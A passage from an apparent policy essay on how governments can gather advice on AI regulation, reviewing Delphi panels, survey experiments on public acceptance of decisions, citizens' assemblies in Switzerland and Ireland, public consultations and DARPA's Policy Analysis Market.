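| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| Governments severely restrict larger AI models on safety grounds | 2.68 | 3.33 |
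| EU rules drive companies and skilled workers abroad | 2.64 | 1.86 |

Ojanen and colleagues emphasise the gap between what experts want and what they expect. Among the developments the experts wanted, the gap is widest for global governance and citizen participation. A traditional Delphi that asked only for forecasts would not have shown this gap, and officials might have taken "unlikely" to mean "unwanted". The last row is an exception, because the experts thought the bad outcome it describes was fairly unlikely. Only three of the 29 experts worked in industry, where worry about that outcome is probably more common, and Ojanen and colleagues say the imbalance may have increased the panel's faith in regulation.

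The experts' main message was that a well-drafted law achieves little without enforcement. In the second round, 80 per cent of respondents opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, and 84 per cent considered enforcement resources important for keeping the rules up to date. Fewer thought it important to define AI in technology-neutral terms, although EU lawmakers have relied on such wording to keep laws from going out of date.

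The researchers found more agreement than they had expected, but they defined it loosely. They counted "high consensus" whenever more than 80 per cent of answers fell on two neighbouring points of the scale. For example, the answers counted as high consensus on severe restrictions for larger models, although 41 per cent of respondents chose "unlikely" and 41 per cent were neutral. The panel was also so small that each person accounted for about five percentage points.

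The written answers revealed differences that the ratings did not. Experts who gave similar ratings for the size of AI's risks were worried about different things, some about concentrated corporate power and disinformation in the next few years, others about the long-term survival of humanity. They would presumably want different laws. The comments also help explain why experts strongly favoured citizen participation when they rated it alone, but placed it last when they had to rank five priorities. One said that participation matters less than having institutions that can act on it. The five priorities were nearly tied, however, with average positions between 2.81 and 3.14. Random answers would put every item at about 3.

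### Truth, pressure or selection

Experts may agree after several Delphi rounds because good arguments persuaded them, because they gave way to the majority, or because the organiser recruited people who already thought alike. Early Delphi experiments used factual questions, so researchers could measure how far each answer was from the truth as well as from the group's median. How far people moved between rounds depended on both distances, which showed both persuasion and conformity. On a question about catastrophe in 2030, researchers can measure only the distance from the median.

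Anonymity reduces social pressure without removing it. Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process* that panellists may treat another member's confidence as a sign of status, though it is a poor guide to expertise, and that people still tend to move towards the majority view once they know it. The MIT researchers showed panellists charts of the whole group's answers. They also pre-filled each person's earlier ratings, which saved time but made it easy to keep an answer without reconsidering it. For some questions, panellists read an AI-written summary of their colleagues' comments, so what the summary emphasised could have influenced many people at once.

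The comments show both persuasion and resistance. One panellist moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to the risks of many AI systems interacting, citing reasons such as the amount of private student data those systems could combine. Another conceded that a rating "may not be consensus" but kept it. The researchers picked the published comments partly for clarity and variety, so readers can't tell from them which reaction was more common. Saeri and colleagues do not report how far ratings moved between rounds. If panellists already agreed in September, neither argument nor pressure within the panel can have produced the agreement.

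Pressure to conform is an even less likely explanation for the European results, because those experts answered each question once and never saw the group's detailed ratings. They agreed because they already held similar views. A panel with more members from industry might have agreed on something else.

Selection is therefore the best-supported explanation in both studies, although neither proves it. Extra rounds can't correct for the missing views of people who never joined the panel. Agreement is still some evidence when panellists have separate sources of information and the question is factual, such as which industries already depend heavily on AI. It is much weaker evidence when everyone has read the same few reports about a danger that has never occurred.

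An organiser could measure the effect of selection by running two panels, one of volunteers and one of researchers drawn at random from a list of recent publications and paid enough that most accept. Members of both panels would answer the same questions, including some that will be settled within a year, before seeing anyone else's views. If the volunteers' initial estimates were higher, the organiser would know that recruitment had shaped the result. Once the short-term questions were settled, the organiser would also have a first indication of which panel to believe.

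## What makes the public accept a decision

Even when a government is satisfied with its experts' advice, it needs the public to accept the decision. Political scientists study this with survey experiments, in which people read about a decision and researchers randomly vary who made it and how. Whether people accept a decision usually depends more on whether they like its content than on how it was made, but both matter. People welcome experts as advisers and designers of policy, and they accept a decision they dislike more readily after a referendum or when parliament has followed a citizens' assembly's advice. Little of this research concerns AI.

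### Experts as designers and as deciders

In 2017 the political scientist Eri Bertsou ran a conjoint experiment with 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania. Participants chose between two ways of making policy on one of five issues. Each description named who would design the policy, who would make the final decision and who would carry it out. Any of these roles could go to national politicians, a committee of independent experts or European Union bodies, and the final decision could also go to a referendum. As in any conjoint experiment, these features varied at random, which shows how much each one affected people's choices.

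People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose a process if experts designed the policy than if the national government did, other things being equal. Having experts instead of a parliamentary committee carry out the policy also added 9 points. Having experts instead of parliament take the final decision made no significant difference, while a referendum added about 5 points. The table shows the gain from using experts instead of elected politicians, overall and for four of the issues.

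| Issue | Experts design the policy | Experts take the final decision | Experts carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five issues | 9 points | No significant effect | 9 points |
| Climate change | 18 | 7.5 | 18 |
| Security and counter-terrorism | 10 | No significant effect | 12 |
| Immigration | 7 | No significant effect | 7 |
| Same-sex partnerships | 6 | No significant effect | 5 |

Bertsou expected people to want experts most on technically complex issues, using climate and security as examples. The results for climate fitted this prediction, but the effects for security were not significantly larger than those for immigration or same-sex partnerships. AI's complexity is therefore not enough reason to assume that people would let experts decide AI policy. Bertsou also described the experts in the experiment as independent, whereas many of the people who know most about advanced AI are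 employed by the companies that sell it.

Vittori, Rojon and Pilet (2024), in *Beyond parliamentarism*, found a similar pattern among 5,008 Italians. Each person read that Italy would introduce an inheritance tax and, separately, that it would legalise soft drugs. The final decision came from parliament, a referendum or a technocratic government (one whose ministers are experts instead of politicians). Some versions included a consultation first, making 12 in all. People rated the process from 1 to 7 for acceptability.

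In the experiment, people found referendums the most acceptable way to decide. Technocratic governments that decided alone were no more acceptable than parliament, and supporters of the inheritance tax seemed to like them less. Opponents of the tax found the process more acceptable when parliament had consulted experts first, but consulting citizens first made no such difference. Everyone consulted in these scenarios endorsed the policy, so the experiment cannot show how people react when parliament overrules its experts.

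Both results support having a Delphi panel advise on a rule for AI models and parliament make the final decision. They offer less support for futarchy, in which prices set by speculators would determine the decision, though neither experiment included questions about markets.

### How much depends on liking the outcome

Bertsou's respondents chose a process without knowing what decision it would produce. Once people know the result, it tends to dominate their judgement. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) argue that democratic governments can gain little acceptance by changing their procedures, because acceptance depends much more on whether people like the outcome. In the two survey experiments of *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, people who got the decision they wanted found it much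 more acceptable than those who didn't.

A referendum seems to make up for only part of the disappointment of losing. In the Italian experiment, opponents of the inheritance tax who had read about a referendum were significantly less satisfied than supporters who had read about a decision by parliament alone. That result leaves out people with neutral views. When Vittori and colleagues counted them as opponents, opponents rated a referendum about as acceptable as supporters rated a decision by parliament. Both comparisons are rough, because the researchers classified people by their views on a related property tax.

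A 2019 experiment at the University of Stuttgart had a different result. 167 students compared 12 pairs of citizens' forums that varied in design and in what they decided about a home for asylum seekers or higher charges for waste disposal. Students gave higher ratings to forums that reached the decision they wanted, but a forum's size and powers mattered more. Comparing designs side by side and judging how "justified" each forum was may have drawn their attention to procedure, and most had also studied social science. Someone who hears on the news that a new rule has banned a favourite AI model may pay much less attention to how officials reached that decision.

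How much the outcome affects acceptance varies with the issue and the question, so these experiments do not give a single figure for it. They suggest that a better process can help most with people who dislike a decision, because people who like it will generally accept it however officials made it. The test of a process is therefore whether people who dislike the result still accept it. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent.

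### Following an assembly's advice

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, tested whether citizens' assemblies make people more willing to accept decisions they oppose ("losers' consent"). They asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the country should pay every adult a basic income of 200 euros a week. Everyone then read about an invented decision that went against their view, made by parliament in half the cases and by referendum in the other half. A third read about a process with no assembly, a third read that an assembly had recommended the decision, and a third read that an assembly had taken their side but parliament or the voters had overruled it.

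Participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression results.

| | Fairness, parliament decides | Fairness, referendum | Acceptance, parliament decides | Acceptance, referendum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Assembly's advice followed | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |
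| Assembly's advice overruled | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

Holding an assembly raised acceptance of parliament's decision by 0.8 points when parliament followed the assembly's advice. A referendum without an assembly raised acceptance by 1.3 points. When parliament overruled the assembly, holding one made almost no difference to acceptance and did not lower it. Most of the benefit from both assemblies and referendums came from people with little trust in politicians.

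Van Dijk and Lefevere reported in 2023 that ignoring an assembly can make a process seem less legitimate than if there had been no assembly. By one count that Germann and colleagues cite, the French government rejected 53 per cent of the climate convention's proposals and changed another 37 per cent, so it may have lost much of the goodwill the convention could have earned.

The Irish result has two possible explanations. Every participant lost, so whenever the assembly's advice prevailed, the assembly had disagreed with the participant. People may have accepted the decision because parliament listened to citizens, or because they learned that a group of ordinary people had studied the question and reached the opposite view. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling some participants that parliament voted before the assembly reported. If people care whether parliament listened,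 a government should commission an assembly only on questions where it is willing to take the advice. If they respond to the assembly's conclusion, publicising its reasons may do as much good.

People respond better when parliament follows an assembly's advice, but they don't want parliament to be bound by it. The Stuttgart students most liked forums that advised elected politicians, then forums whose proposals went to a referendum, and least liked forums with binding powers. In *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2025) ran identical conjoint experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland and found citizens in all three countries very reluctant to give such forums power. This fits Lafont's objection that a binding assembly requires blind deference from everyone else.

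The students' other preferences would make an assembly more expensive. They favoured large groups over small ones and face-to-face meetings over online discussion. Choosing members at random instead of accepting volunteers raised a forum's rating by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also preferred a recommendation supported by 64 per cent of members to one supported by 52 per cent, but they did not prefer 88 per cent support to 64 per cent.

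### Who sits in the assembly

Random selection does not guarantee that an assembly resembles the public, and Germann tested how much this matters in a second Irish experiment, with 1,308 people in late 2022. The decision was again about basic income and again went against every participant's view. This time parliament always made the final decision, and the assembly always agreed with it. Participants read that the assembly had closely mirrored the population, had included too many university graduates, or had included too many people who disagreed with them about basic income.

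An assembly that mirrored the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with a decision by parliament alone. When graduates were over-represented by 5 percentage points, the gain in perceived fairness fell by about half, and the gain in acceptance by more than two-thirds. Over-representing people on the other side of the issue by 5 points also roughly halved the benefit, and over-representing them by 20 points removed it.

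Chance alone often produces an imbalance of 5 points. If half the population opposes strict limits on AI models, about 18 per cent of purely random draws of 100 people will include at least 55 opponents. Organisers can prevent this with a quota for opinions, but Germann notes that they rarely use one.

The usual demographic quotas for citizens' assemblies may concentrate on the wrong traits. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the UK which of two invented assembly members would better represent them. For a general assembly, 1,151 people saw each candidate's demographic traits and political party, and supporting a different party counted most against a candidate. For an assembly on climate change, the same people saw candidates' concern about climate instead of their party, and climate concern mattered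 most. When another 576 people saw both, party mattered more than climate concern, and both mattered more than any demographic trait. Demographics still had some influence. For the general assembly, people aged 16 to 29 were 21 percentage points less likely to choose a candidate from a different age group.

Kalayci and colleagues also simulated selecting 40-member panels from their 1,151 respondents, to see whether the usual quotas would indirectly balance opinions. Multiplying their measure of error by 40 gives the number of panel members who would have to be replaced for a panel to match the respondents' views on climate.

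| How the panel was selected | Average number of seats out of place |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.8 |
| With demographic quotas | 3.8 |
| With demographic and party quotas | 3.6 |
| With quotas for climate concern as well | 1.4 |

An assembly on AI could likewise match the census on demographics and still contain too many enthusiasts or too many people who fear AI. Organisers could ask volunteers how worried they are about AI and set quotas based on their answers, although some volunteers might misstate their views to improve their chances of selection.

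Choosing the better of two imaginary members doesn't show whether someone would accept a whole assembly's recommendations. However, Pow, van Dijk and Marien found in 2020 that people who saw an assembly's members as "people like me" considered it more legitimate and were more willing to accept its conclusions. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* describes research on a forum about whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. People there cared most about including members who shared their position on the union with Britain, the trait most closely related to the issue.

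### What people want from AI rules

The largest of these experiments deals directly with AI. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

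Averaged over the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. They preferred governments over firms and international over national rules by only about 3 points each. These figures understate how strongly people preferred one option when the proposals differed, because the two proposals in a pair shared any given feature about 43 per cent of the time. After correction, people chose safety over innovation about 61 per cent of the time and governments over firms about 53 per cent.

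People could choose the government proposal 53 per cent of the time even if most of them leaned towards firms writing the rules. Suppose 40 per cent of people chose the government proposal 70 per cent of the time, and the other 60 per cent chose it 42 per cent of the time. Together, they would choose it about 53 per cent of the time. The average also hides large differences between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
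|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No significant preference |

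China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, were the countries where people did not prefer international rules. People had no clear preference between governments and firms for setting rules on AI in the workplace, but they preferred governments for rules on AI in policing and warfare.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match these preferences. Their experiment did not test this, since no participant had to accept a rule they disliked. They also did not ask participants how a government should gather advice, and "government authorities" could use any of the four methods. But even proposals with the less popular features were rated above the midpoint of the scale on average. Support for AI rules therefore seems to depend fairly little on who writes them, which may leave governments some freedom to choose a method for its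 accuracy.

### Accepting defeat in an online vote

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, came closer to testing losers' consent, although AI helped run the process and the policies concerned the workplace. They had 181 Americans vote online on three proposals, such as a $30 hourly minimum wage, then told all of them that all three decisions had gone against them. Before hearing each result, about half explored a display of other participants' likely views and listened to recordings of them talking about their lives. About half had also given a 45-minute interview to an AI interviewer a week earlier.

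Among people who had not given an interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations. It raised willingness to comply by about half as much, a result just short of statistical significance. It did not change their views on the policies. Among people who had given an interview, trust rose by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse to losing. If so, a government that consults people at length and then decides against them may gain less trust than it hopes.

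The display was also misleading, because the researchers had selected profiles whose average opinion matched the decision they were about to announce. Participants who saw these profiles trusted the decision more, so the display raised the vote's perceived legitimacy without making the vote fairer. An organiser could do the same with a real assembly by publishing only the stories of members who agreed with its recommendation.

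In later interviews, several participants wanted better reasons for the decisions. One objected that majority support was "not a reason" for a policy, because it did not show whether the policy would be good for business. A Delphi panel's written explanations might satisfy that person, but a market price would not, because it comes without reasons.

### From hypothetical choices to real acceptance

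All these experiments told participants about the procedure. In ordinary life, someone might learn of a new AI rule from a headline or a politician they dislike, and never hear about the panel or assembly behind it, so the effects of procedure are probably smaller there. Rating your willingness to accept a decision at 7 out of 10 also has no consequences for the person answering. None of the experiments measured whether people would act on their opposition to an AI rule, for example by voting against the government, joining a protest or using a banned model through a foreign website.

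There are some reasons to take the findings seriously. Germann points to field experiments and observational studies whose results resemble those of survey experiments on political procedures. When researchers surveyed people repeatedly during a real land-use dispute, those who thought the process was fair trusted the authority more and were more willing to accept the outcome. The preference for referendums over parliament also appeared in three separate experiments covering eight European countries, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one survey's wording.

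Germann and colleagues warn that such experiments probably predict real behaviour only if people already know the institutions involved. They chose Ireland because about two-thirds of its voters had heard of the national citizens' assembly and about half could correctly describe its main features. Far fewer people probably know what a Delphi panel is, so first reactions to one may change once people see it at work.

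None of these experiments compares all four methods, and none includes a prediction market. Several include citizens' assemblies and two include experts, but none distinguishes a Delphi panel from an expert survey. Bertsou's expert committee had to reach agreement, so it was more like an ordinary meeting than either a Delphi panel or a survey. The public may well trust an assembly on AI more than a market, but the evidence for this is indirect.

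A direct test is feasible. Researchers could explain all four methods to participants, then describe a ministry that used one of them, followed or rejected the advice, and decided to restrict an AI model or release it. That makes 16 versions, and two more in which the ministry decides without advice would bring the total to 18. Half the participants would get the decision they wanted and half would not. With 400 people for each version, about as many as in the Italian experiment, the study would need 7,200 participants, slightly fewer than Bertsou surveyed. To measure action as well as stated opinion, the researchers could offer everyone a real petition to their legislators about the rule and count how many signed.

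## What citizens' assemblies on AI have produced

Those experiments used invented assemblies, but real ones have also met to discuss AI. One in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025. Most of them set a general direction for policy and leave the hard details to officials. The assembly's members rated the process very highly, but no public authority had agreed to reply to them. Irish parliamentarians and a Scottish university have since called for more assemblies, though Ireland's government has so far preferred other kinds of body.

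### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends in Lausanne. The AI Center at EPFL, the city's technical university, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in assemblies chosen by lot, designed and ran the process. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. The organisers sent a questionnaire about AI to every address and asked whether people could attend for four days. Of the 734 who answered, 177 volunteered. The organisers then drew 40 members, giving some volunteers a higher chance than others so that the group would better match the population in age, sex, education and political views.

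| | Answered the questionnaire (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From Vaud, the canton where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The weighted draw removed the surplus of graduates among the volunteers and some of the surplus of people from Vaud. The remaining gaps are small, since each member makes up 2.5 per cent of a group of 40. A bigger problem is that nine in ten of the people invited never answered, and the organisers suspect that some felt they knew too little about AI. The members were also keen voters in Switzerland's frequent referendums. If people who avoid both AI and politics don't volunteer, a weighted draw can't include them.

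The organisers also did not balance the group by opinion of AI, although their questionnaire had asked about it. Among those who answered, 37 per cent felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31 per cent felt negative, so a quota would have been easy to set.

### Briefings, drafts and votes

Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, gave the opening talk on how AI works, how much computing power and energy it needs, and what Switzerland is doing. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation, security and dependence on foreign technology. Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke on the second day.

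By the end of the first weekend, the members had sorted their concerns into eight clusters. On the third day they merged these into five issues, and five working groups each wrote objectives for one of them. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, some for policymakers and some for society at large. The whole assembly debated the drafts and voted where necessary, aiming to keep two of each kind for every issue. Staff edited the text on a large screen while the members watched, and EPFL published the French wording exactly as the members had approved it. (The English translation lists only 19 proposals.)

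The members can therefore claim the text as their own. But EPFL's final report gives no vote totals, so a minister can't tell which of the Swiss proposals had nearly everyone's support and which passed narrowly. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes a different process for the Edinburgh exchange, the one-day stakeholder event discussed earlier. Participants at each table wrote three policy actions on cards, facilitators grouped the cards on a wall, and the university drew up the recommendations afterwards, using AI tools for parts of the report.

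Both universities also had something to gain. The Swiss members asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient, after hearing twice from an EPFL professor. They may well have thought this was the best use of the money. In the survey, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Still, the request would be more convincing if a speaker had argued for spending the money on something else. The Edinburgh case is more awkward because the university itself recommended that the UK government make it the partner of a standing citizens' assembly and give long-term funding to the national supercomputer, which the university hosts.

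### What the Swiss members asked for

The members want a new federal office to draw up and carry out a national AI strategy. They propose a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and changes to unemployment insurance to help people move into new careers. They also want a label that certifies human work, stronger copyright, a law on good practice with an independent body to audit compliance, and a federal task force on cybercrime. They recommend more spending on sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance so that people keep meeting in person.

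None of the proposals includes a budget, a deadline or any other number. This hardly matters for some, such as the cybercrime task force, because a government that agreed with the idea could settle its staff and powers in the usual way. Other proposals leave out the hardest part. The tax proposal leaves open whether the company that sells an AI system or the employer that uses it would pay, and in either case officials would have to show that AI had caused the job losses.

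Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, raised that difficulty in June 2026 (Oireachtas, 2026). A deputy had told the Dáil, the lower house, that Covalen, a company that works for Meta, was making 720 people redundant and blamed AI for 540 of the cuts. Martin asked whether AI was doing such workers' jobs or whether companies were cutting staff to pay for their investments in AI, a question that a tax inspector would have to answer for every company.

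The members suggested a tamper-proof digital signature as the label for human work. A signature can show who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but it can't show that the signer wrote the file without AI. For that, someone would have to check how people work or trust what they say about it.

The members also did not say how much risk from AI is acceptable, which is the question that supporters of dividing the work between experts and citizens most want an assembly to answer. The members could choose their own issues, and mostly chose institutions, education and work. A government that wants citizens to weigh the harm of missing a danger against the harm of banning something needlessly will have to ask them directly.

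### Comparison with polls and experts

The questionnaire let respondents choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, so the members' proposals can be compared with what a larger group wanted beforehand.

| Priority | Share of all choices in the survey | What the assembly proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 36.4% | Courses on data protection, and independent audits |
| Ethical guidelines and transparency | 21.8% | A law on good practice, and a label for human work |
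| Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI | 21.3% | Nothing specific |
| Preventing unemployment and supporting workers | 9.1% | Four proposals, including the tax and money for retraining |
| Economic considerations | 6.2% | Funding for AI research and development |
| Equitable access | 5.2% | Public education and training |

The assembly gave much more attention to work than the survey's respondents did, and much less to dangerous AI. In the preamble to their proposals, the members called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own, but they did not turn this into a proposal. Four days of discussion may have changed the members' priorities, or the difference may have arisen because they had room for five issues while respondents could choose only two. Among respondents, 59 per cent were very or extremely concerned about job losses, so many may have worried about jobs but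 worried about privacy more.

The survey had no questions about the assembly's most distinctive ideas. Ninety per cent of respondents agreed that AI systems should always tell people they are dealing with a machine. Assembly members proposed the reverse, a mark for what humans make, which might be more practical if most text and images eventually come from AI. They also proposed more money for scouts, which is unlikely to have been an option in a multiple-choice survey on AI policy.

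The members reached much the same conclusions on institutions and education as people who work on AI policy. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025) lists recommendations that Irish parliamentarians made after months of hearings, including a national AI office to lead policy, AI education from primary school to the workplace, and compulsory assessments of high-risk AI in public services. The European experts in the Policy Delphi likewise stressed enforcement. A minister could use this agreement to show that ordinary people support such measures, but would learn little new from it. The agreement is also not fully independent, because the members had learned about AI from experts.

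### A warmer view of AI

After the last session, 39 of the 40 members filled in a questionnaire. On a scale that went up to 11, their average ratings were 9.8 for EPFL's neutrality, 10.1 for the respect shown in discussions and 10.4 for their satisfaction with the final report. On average, they also reported a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant change.

The change may have come from the briefings, from two weeks of paying unusual attention to AI, or from a wish to please generous hosts. The organisers could have used the 137 volunteers who were not selected as a comparison group. All of them had answered the first questionnaire, so asking them the same questions again in mid-November would have shown how much opinions shifted without an assembly.

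If the change was real, the members came to like AI more but still asked for a new law, an audit body and a tax. A government that hopes an assembly will reduce opposition to AI might see that happen and also face demands for stricter rules.

### Proposals without a recipient

The Swiss members presented their proposals "in the hope that they will be well received". They addressed about half of them to policymakers, but EPFL's report names no public body that had commissioned the work or agreed to reply. Three months after the assembly, EPFL published the proposals as a basis for further discussion, and said that the next steps were to publicise them and look for ways to feed them into later debates. Nobody promised the Swiss assembly anything, unlike the French climate convention, to which the president made a promise he did not keep. Making no promise was more honest, but it gave politicians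 even less reason to act.

An earlier panel in England, the People's Panel on AI, met for a week around the AI Safety Summit that the UK government hosted in November 2023. Its members heard from experts, attended public events and followed news from the summit. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). The Swiss members, who had heard from national politicians, asked first for a federal office. Each group may have chosen the level of government it had just been hearing about.

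The United Nations' scientific panel on AI includes only experts and has no power to govern, so it is not what the English members wanted.

### Ireland's unanswered recommendation

Ireland has more experience of citizens' assemblies than almost any other country, and its parliamentary committee on AI wants one on "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology". RTÉ, the national broadcaster, reported that the committee held hearings in five months of 2025. The committee made the assembly one of 85 recommendations that December and repeated the request in a second report on 9 June 2026. James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair, argued in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier assemblies had built agreement on difficult issues and that AI, which could affect up to 40 per cent of Irish jobs, justified another. Fine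 Gael is one of the parties in government.

A week later, Martin answered 20 questions in the Dáil about the government's AI strategy, and nobody mentioned the assembly. He spoke about a forum in which the government, trade unions and employers would examine AI's effects on the workplace. In October, The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) reported his plan to lead a group of ministers on AI's regulation and impact. He announced the workplace forum the next day (The Irish Times, *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach*, 2026). On 3 November, Geoghegan was still proposing an assembly (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026), almost eleven months after the committee first asked for one.

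These bodies would not replace an assembly. A cabinet committee coordinates ministers, and unions and employers represent organised interests at work. Neither includes a patient who worries about AI diagnosis or a pensioner who has lost money to a deepfake scam. Procedure is not a major obstacle, because the two houses of parliament set up assemblies by passing resolutions, as Martin explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). He also told the Dáil in June that the government already consults children and young people on other subjects and should do so on AI. Ireland has held a youth assembly on AI before, and the Department of Enterprise's *National Youth Assembly on Artificial Intelligence Report* includes its recommendations to a minister.

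Few people in the UK seem to be asking specifically for a citizens' assembly on AI. The petition *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, listed on Parallel Parliament, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. It would have required the government to enact everything the assembly recommended, a power that most people in survey experiments did not want assemblies to have. The many UK adults who feel they lack a say over AI may want more influence without having a particular method in mind.

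### What governments did with public comments

Governments more often ask for written comments, which anyone can send, than convene citizens' assemblies. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three such consultations on AI. The United States asked whether developers should publish powerful models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. Australia asked about safe and responsible AI in general, and Colombia asked about a draft plan for adopting AI ethically.

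| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | About five weeks in 2024 | About nine weeks in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (57.5%) |
| What the government published | A report that mentioned the consultation but did not show how it had influenced the conclusions | A response that matched public concerns to planned measures | A final plan, six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content |

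About one American in a million took part in the US agency's consultation. It posed nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. In Colombia, the ministry did not attach the draft plan to its call for comments, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. Australia made more effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and 11 smaller meetings. Its consultation also coincided with an official report on Robodebt, a scandal in which the government had used an automated system to demand welfare repayments unlawfully. This may have given more people than usual a reason to comment.

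Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive and that such consultations are unlikely to build trust. The first conclusion seems harsh on Australia, which set up a temporary expert group after submissions called for specialised oversight. Colombia's ministry told them that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones, though they had only six days to do so. A government may have good reason to leave its policy unchanged, because a few hundred self-selected people do not represent the country. It should still explain why it rejected their suggestions, which the American and Colombian governments did not do.

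The second conclusion, about trust, is plausible but untested, because Aaronson and Moreno compared documents and did not survey the commenters. The experiments in the previous section gave conflicting results on whether overruling an assembly does harm.

Few people outside a consultation will notice how it ended, so any direct harm probably falls mainly on participants, who know what they wrote and can look for it in the final policy. The wider harm may come the next time a government asks for views. On average across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. People who doubt this have little reason to spend an evening answering 52 sub-questions or four days in Lausanne.

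## Who answers for the advice, and who can corrupt it

Advice can be wrong because the question was hard or because someone with an interest in the answer interfered. In either case, a government needs to know who must explain the mistake and who could have caused it. Prediction markets do worst on both counts, because nobody has to explain a price and some traders can profit from secrets or from changing the outcome they bet on. The other methods have organisers whom a minister can question, but they also have the most power to steer the result. Scientific panels that publish their members' names are the easiest to hold to account, though governments usually help choose the members.

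| Method | Who can explain a bad result | Who is best placed to bend it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | Nobody, for the price; the operator, for the rules and payouts | Insiders, manipulators and people who control the event |
| Delphi panel | The organiser | The organiser, and panellists with a stake in the answer |
| Expert survey | The researchers who publish it | Funders and question-writers |
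| Citizens' assembly | The organisers | Whoever chooses the speakers and the framing |
| Named scientific panel | The chair and listed members | Whoever appoints the members |

### The Policy Analysis Market

The US military's research agency, DARPA, began funding work on prediction markets in 2001. The best-known project in this work was the Policy Analysis Market. Its history comes mainly from *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* by Hanson, one of the market's designers. Traders would have forecast political instability, military activity and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries for each quarter. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and how that would affect oil prices. An outside firm, the Economist Intelligence Unit, would have judged the outcomes.

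The organisers expected to lose money to the traders and had budgeted 50,000 dollars to cover the losses, so they limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. They planned to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, each given 100 dollars, and to admit the public in January.

On 28 July two senators complained that the project would let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. Hanson calls this false, although traders would have forecast the total number of Western casualties from terrorism. The organisers had also made the mistake easy to make, because a sample screen on their website showed, faintly in the background, bets on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and on a North Korean missile attack. The next morning the defence secretary cancelled the whole programme. Hanson says that nobody in Congress had asked whether the accusation was correct or whether the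 organisers could drop the offending parts, and that DARPA had said nothing.

The market therefore left no evidence about its accuracy. It might have ended anyway, because the Senate had already voted to cut off funding for the office responsible over privacy worries about a different project. The bet limits would have made the market almost useless for profiting from an attack, but this did not help once the senators had called it a casino for terrorists.

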